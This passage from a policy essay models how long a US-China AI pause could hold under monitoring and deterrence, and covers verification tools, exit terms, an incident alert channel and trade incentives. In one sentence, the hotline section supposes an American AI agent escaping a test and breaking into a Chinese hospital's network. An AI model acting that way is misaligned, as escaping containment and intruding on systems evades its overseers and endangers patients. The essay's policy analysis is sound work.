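The less time there is to respond, the faster inspectors have to work. At month 18, deterrence requires 0.054 findings a month, just under the limit of 0.056. At month 24, it requires 0.067. Inspecting at that rate would leave each country with 0.70, so both would rather race. The agreement fails at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months (0.383/0.056).

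The table shows the last month in which the agreement can hold, depending on the price of monitoring and how long a country needs to restart its own programme after it catches the other cheating.

| Price of monitoring | Restart is immediate | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gan's baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

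At double the price, each country would pay for at most 0.028 findings a month, too few to sustain the agreement even on the first day. At half the price, the agreement holds until month 31.8. The model stops applying then because the pause is due to end before a cheater could catch up.

By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, restraint in Gan's example would last only until month 10.9. A pause that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove this time limit, because a country that cheated late would have no more computing power than one that cheated early.

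### When the two countries are nearly equal

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could then start at Gan's baseline price, though one could at half that price.

If the countries are equally capable, a cheater is ahead from the first day. The time to respond then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of progress is enough, no agreement is possible. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4.

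A large lead therefore gives inspectors more time, which partly supports Anthropic's case for widening America's lead. But it can also make the follower less willing to cooperate. If the leader would gain 60 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement and more from cheating, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9.

### Which numbers are invented

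Gan made up the values of survival and control, the risks and costs in the payoff table, and the price of monitoring. He writes that there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control. He also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated, however late in the pause that happened. If that time shrinks too, the agreement may end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The dates are therefore useful for comparing versions of an agreement, but not for predicting how long a real one would last.

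The payoff table uses a 40 percent risk from a race, but the figure in Gan's own takeoff scenario is 80 percent. At 80 percent, restarting would be worth −0.2 to the country that caught the cheater, while waiting would be worth at least 0. That country would prefer to wait, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from a race is low enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

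If the risk is much lower, racing is more attractive and the countries have less reason to pay for monitoring. When a race carries a 28 percent risk, the agreement fails almost immediately at the baseline price and after 5.3 months at half that price.

In the model, being overtaken is also a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader and still finish second, even if the leader waited the full 36 months. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it to attack. The model also assumes that findings of violations are always true and public. Real evidence is often ambiguous, and a government that learned of a violation from a spy might not want to show its proof.

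### What inspectors could check today

In Gan's model, the agreement depends largely on the cost and speed of monitoring, and therefore on the tools inspectors have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 such tools. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. The treaty would restrict research as well as chips, because better methods let developers build stronger models with the same computing power.

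Governments could use the simplest tools for checking compliance almost immediately. They could pay whistleblowers, interview researchers, and have several employees at each developer sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments would also keep using spies and satellites. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects.

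Inspectors could also work inside known developers. The United States has kept government inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, an arrangement similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could read a developer's code and report only violations, much as the inspectors at Votkinsk looked only at what left the factory. But each country would have to trust that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

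Tools that show what a chip is being used for need much more research before governments can rely on them. They would also work only on chips that inspectors know about, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. About half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and no known technique could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater would eventually need a bigger, more visible site.

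AI that can do research by itself makes secret projects harder to find, because a project run by AI needs mainly chips rather than scarce experts, any of whom might talk. Whistleblowers are the best verification tool governments already have, and they may become much less useful while governments wait for better tools.

Gan's 32 percent is a modest target, and existing methods might meet it for a large project, but nobody has measured how likely they are to find one within a year. A right to inspect also achieves little if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

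### How an agreement should end

Before signing an agreement, governments will want to know how they can leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly describe how a single country can leave.

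Finke recommends that limits on AI last for a fixed period, after which a new organization would decide when development could safely continue. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to react if a country outside the agreement started building one.

A right to leave openly weakens deterrence only slightly in Gan's game. The other country would also restart, so the one that left would get 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it could hope for by cheating in secret. A fixed end date is riskier, because developers could spend the last months preparing to race.

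Finke assumes that governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A stronger agreement would give each member a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt development by withholding its key. That would come close to the penalty a legislature can impose at home, but the infrastructure for such keys doesn't exist yet.

### A line for reporting accidents

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

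Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their summit days later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describe it in almost identical words. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

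The channel could build some trust. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the breach was an accident and not an attack. But the caller would have to admit a failure and perhaps reveal what its AI could do, so a government has reason to call late or not at all. The other side may also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

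The channel could help a later agreement, even though it includes no penalties and doesn't change what a country gains by racing. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding to cheating shortens the agreement by about four months, so governments would benefit from a way to settle suspicions within days. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles.

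Such channels can also disappear. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not survive the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

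Domestic law could build more trust than another meeting. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. If an American law required inspections, those officials could check the answer for themselves.

### Sharing safety research

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would build trust, since inspectors from both countries would at least agree on what they were measuring.

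Safety research can also change incentives. Gan considers an agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does. In the takeoff scenario, this cuts the risk during and after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the payoff table lowers the risk from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive and each country will pay for more monitoring, so the agreement holds until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

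This works because the follower goes back to its own, weaker safety programme if the agreement collapses. Published research would stay available and make racing safer too. By Gan's formulas, if it cut every risk in the payoff table by a third, a race would be worth 1.4 to each country instead of 1.0, and no agreement could start at the baseline price. That isn't a reason to keep safety research secret, because the risk from a race would fall from 40 to 27 percent. But governments shouldn't assume that sharing it will also make them more willing to stop racing.

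### Trading access for safety

A coalition could follow the Montreal Protocol's example by selling advanced chips, or opening its markets, only to countries that accept its safety rules. Its position would be strong because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and three supply most of the software for designing them. A Gulf country that wanted a large data centre would have good reason to accept inspections in return for the chips.

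Offering a rival access to chips and markets gives it a reason to join an agreement, and withdrawing that access punishes cheating. If the follower in Gan's game lost another 0.5 in trade for refusing the agreement or getting caught breaking it, the agreement would last until a little after month 25, about as long as with matched safety research. Inspectors would still have to detect the cheating before it could be punished.

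China has less to lose than a Gulf state, because the United States already denies it the best chips. The coalition would have to offer some relief from those controls, as the Montreal Protocol offered money. But the extra chips would speed up a secret Chinese programme if China later broke the agreement.

An American-led coalition would also do nothing to reassure China that the United States would comply. In Gan's game, both countries need a reason not to cheat. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan supply machines, materials and chips that American developers cannot do without, so they could in principle cut off either country. But threatening the United States would mean confronting the government they rely on for their defence.
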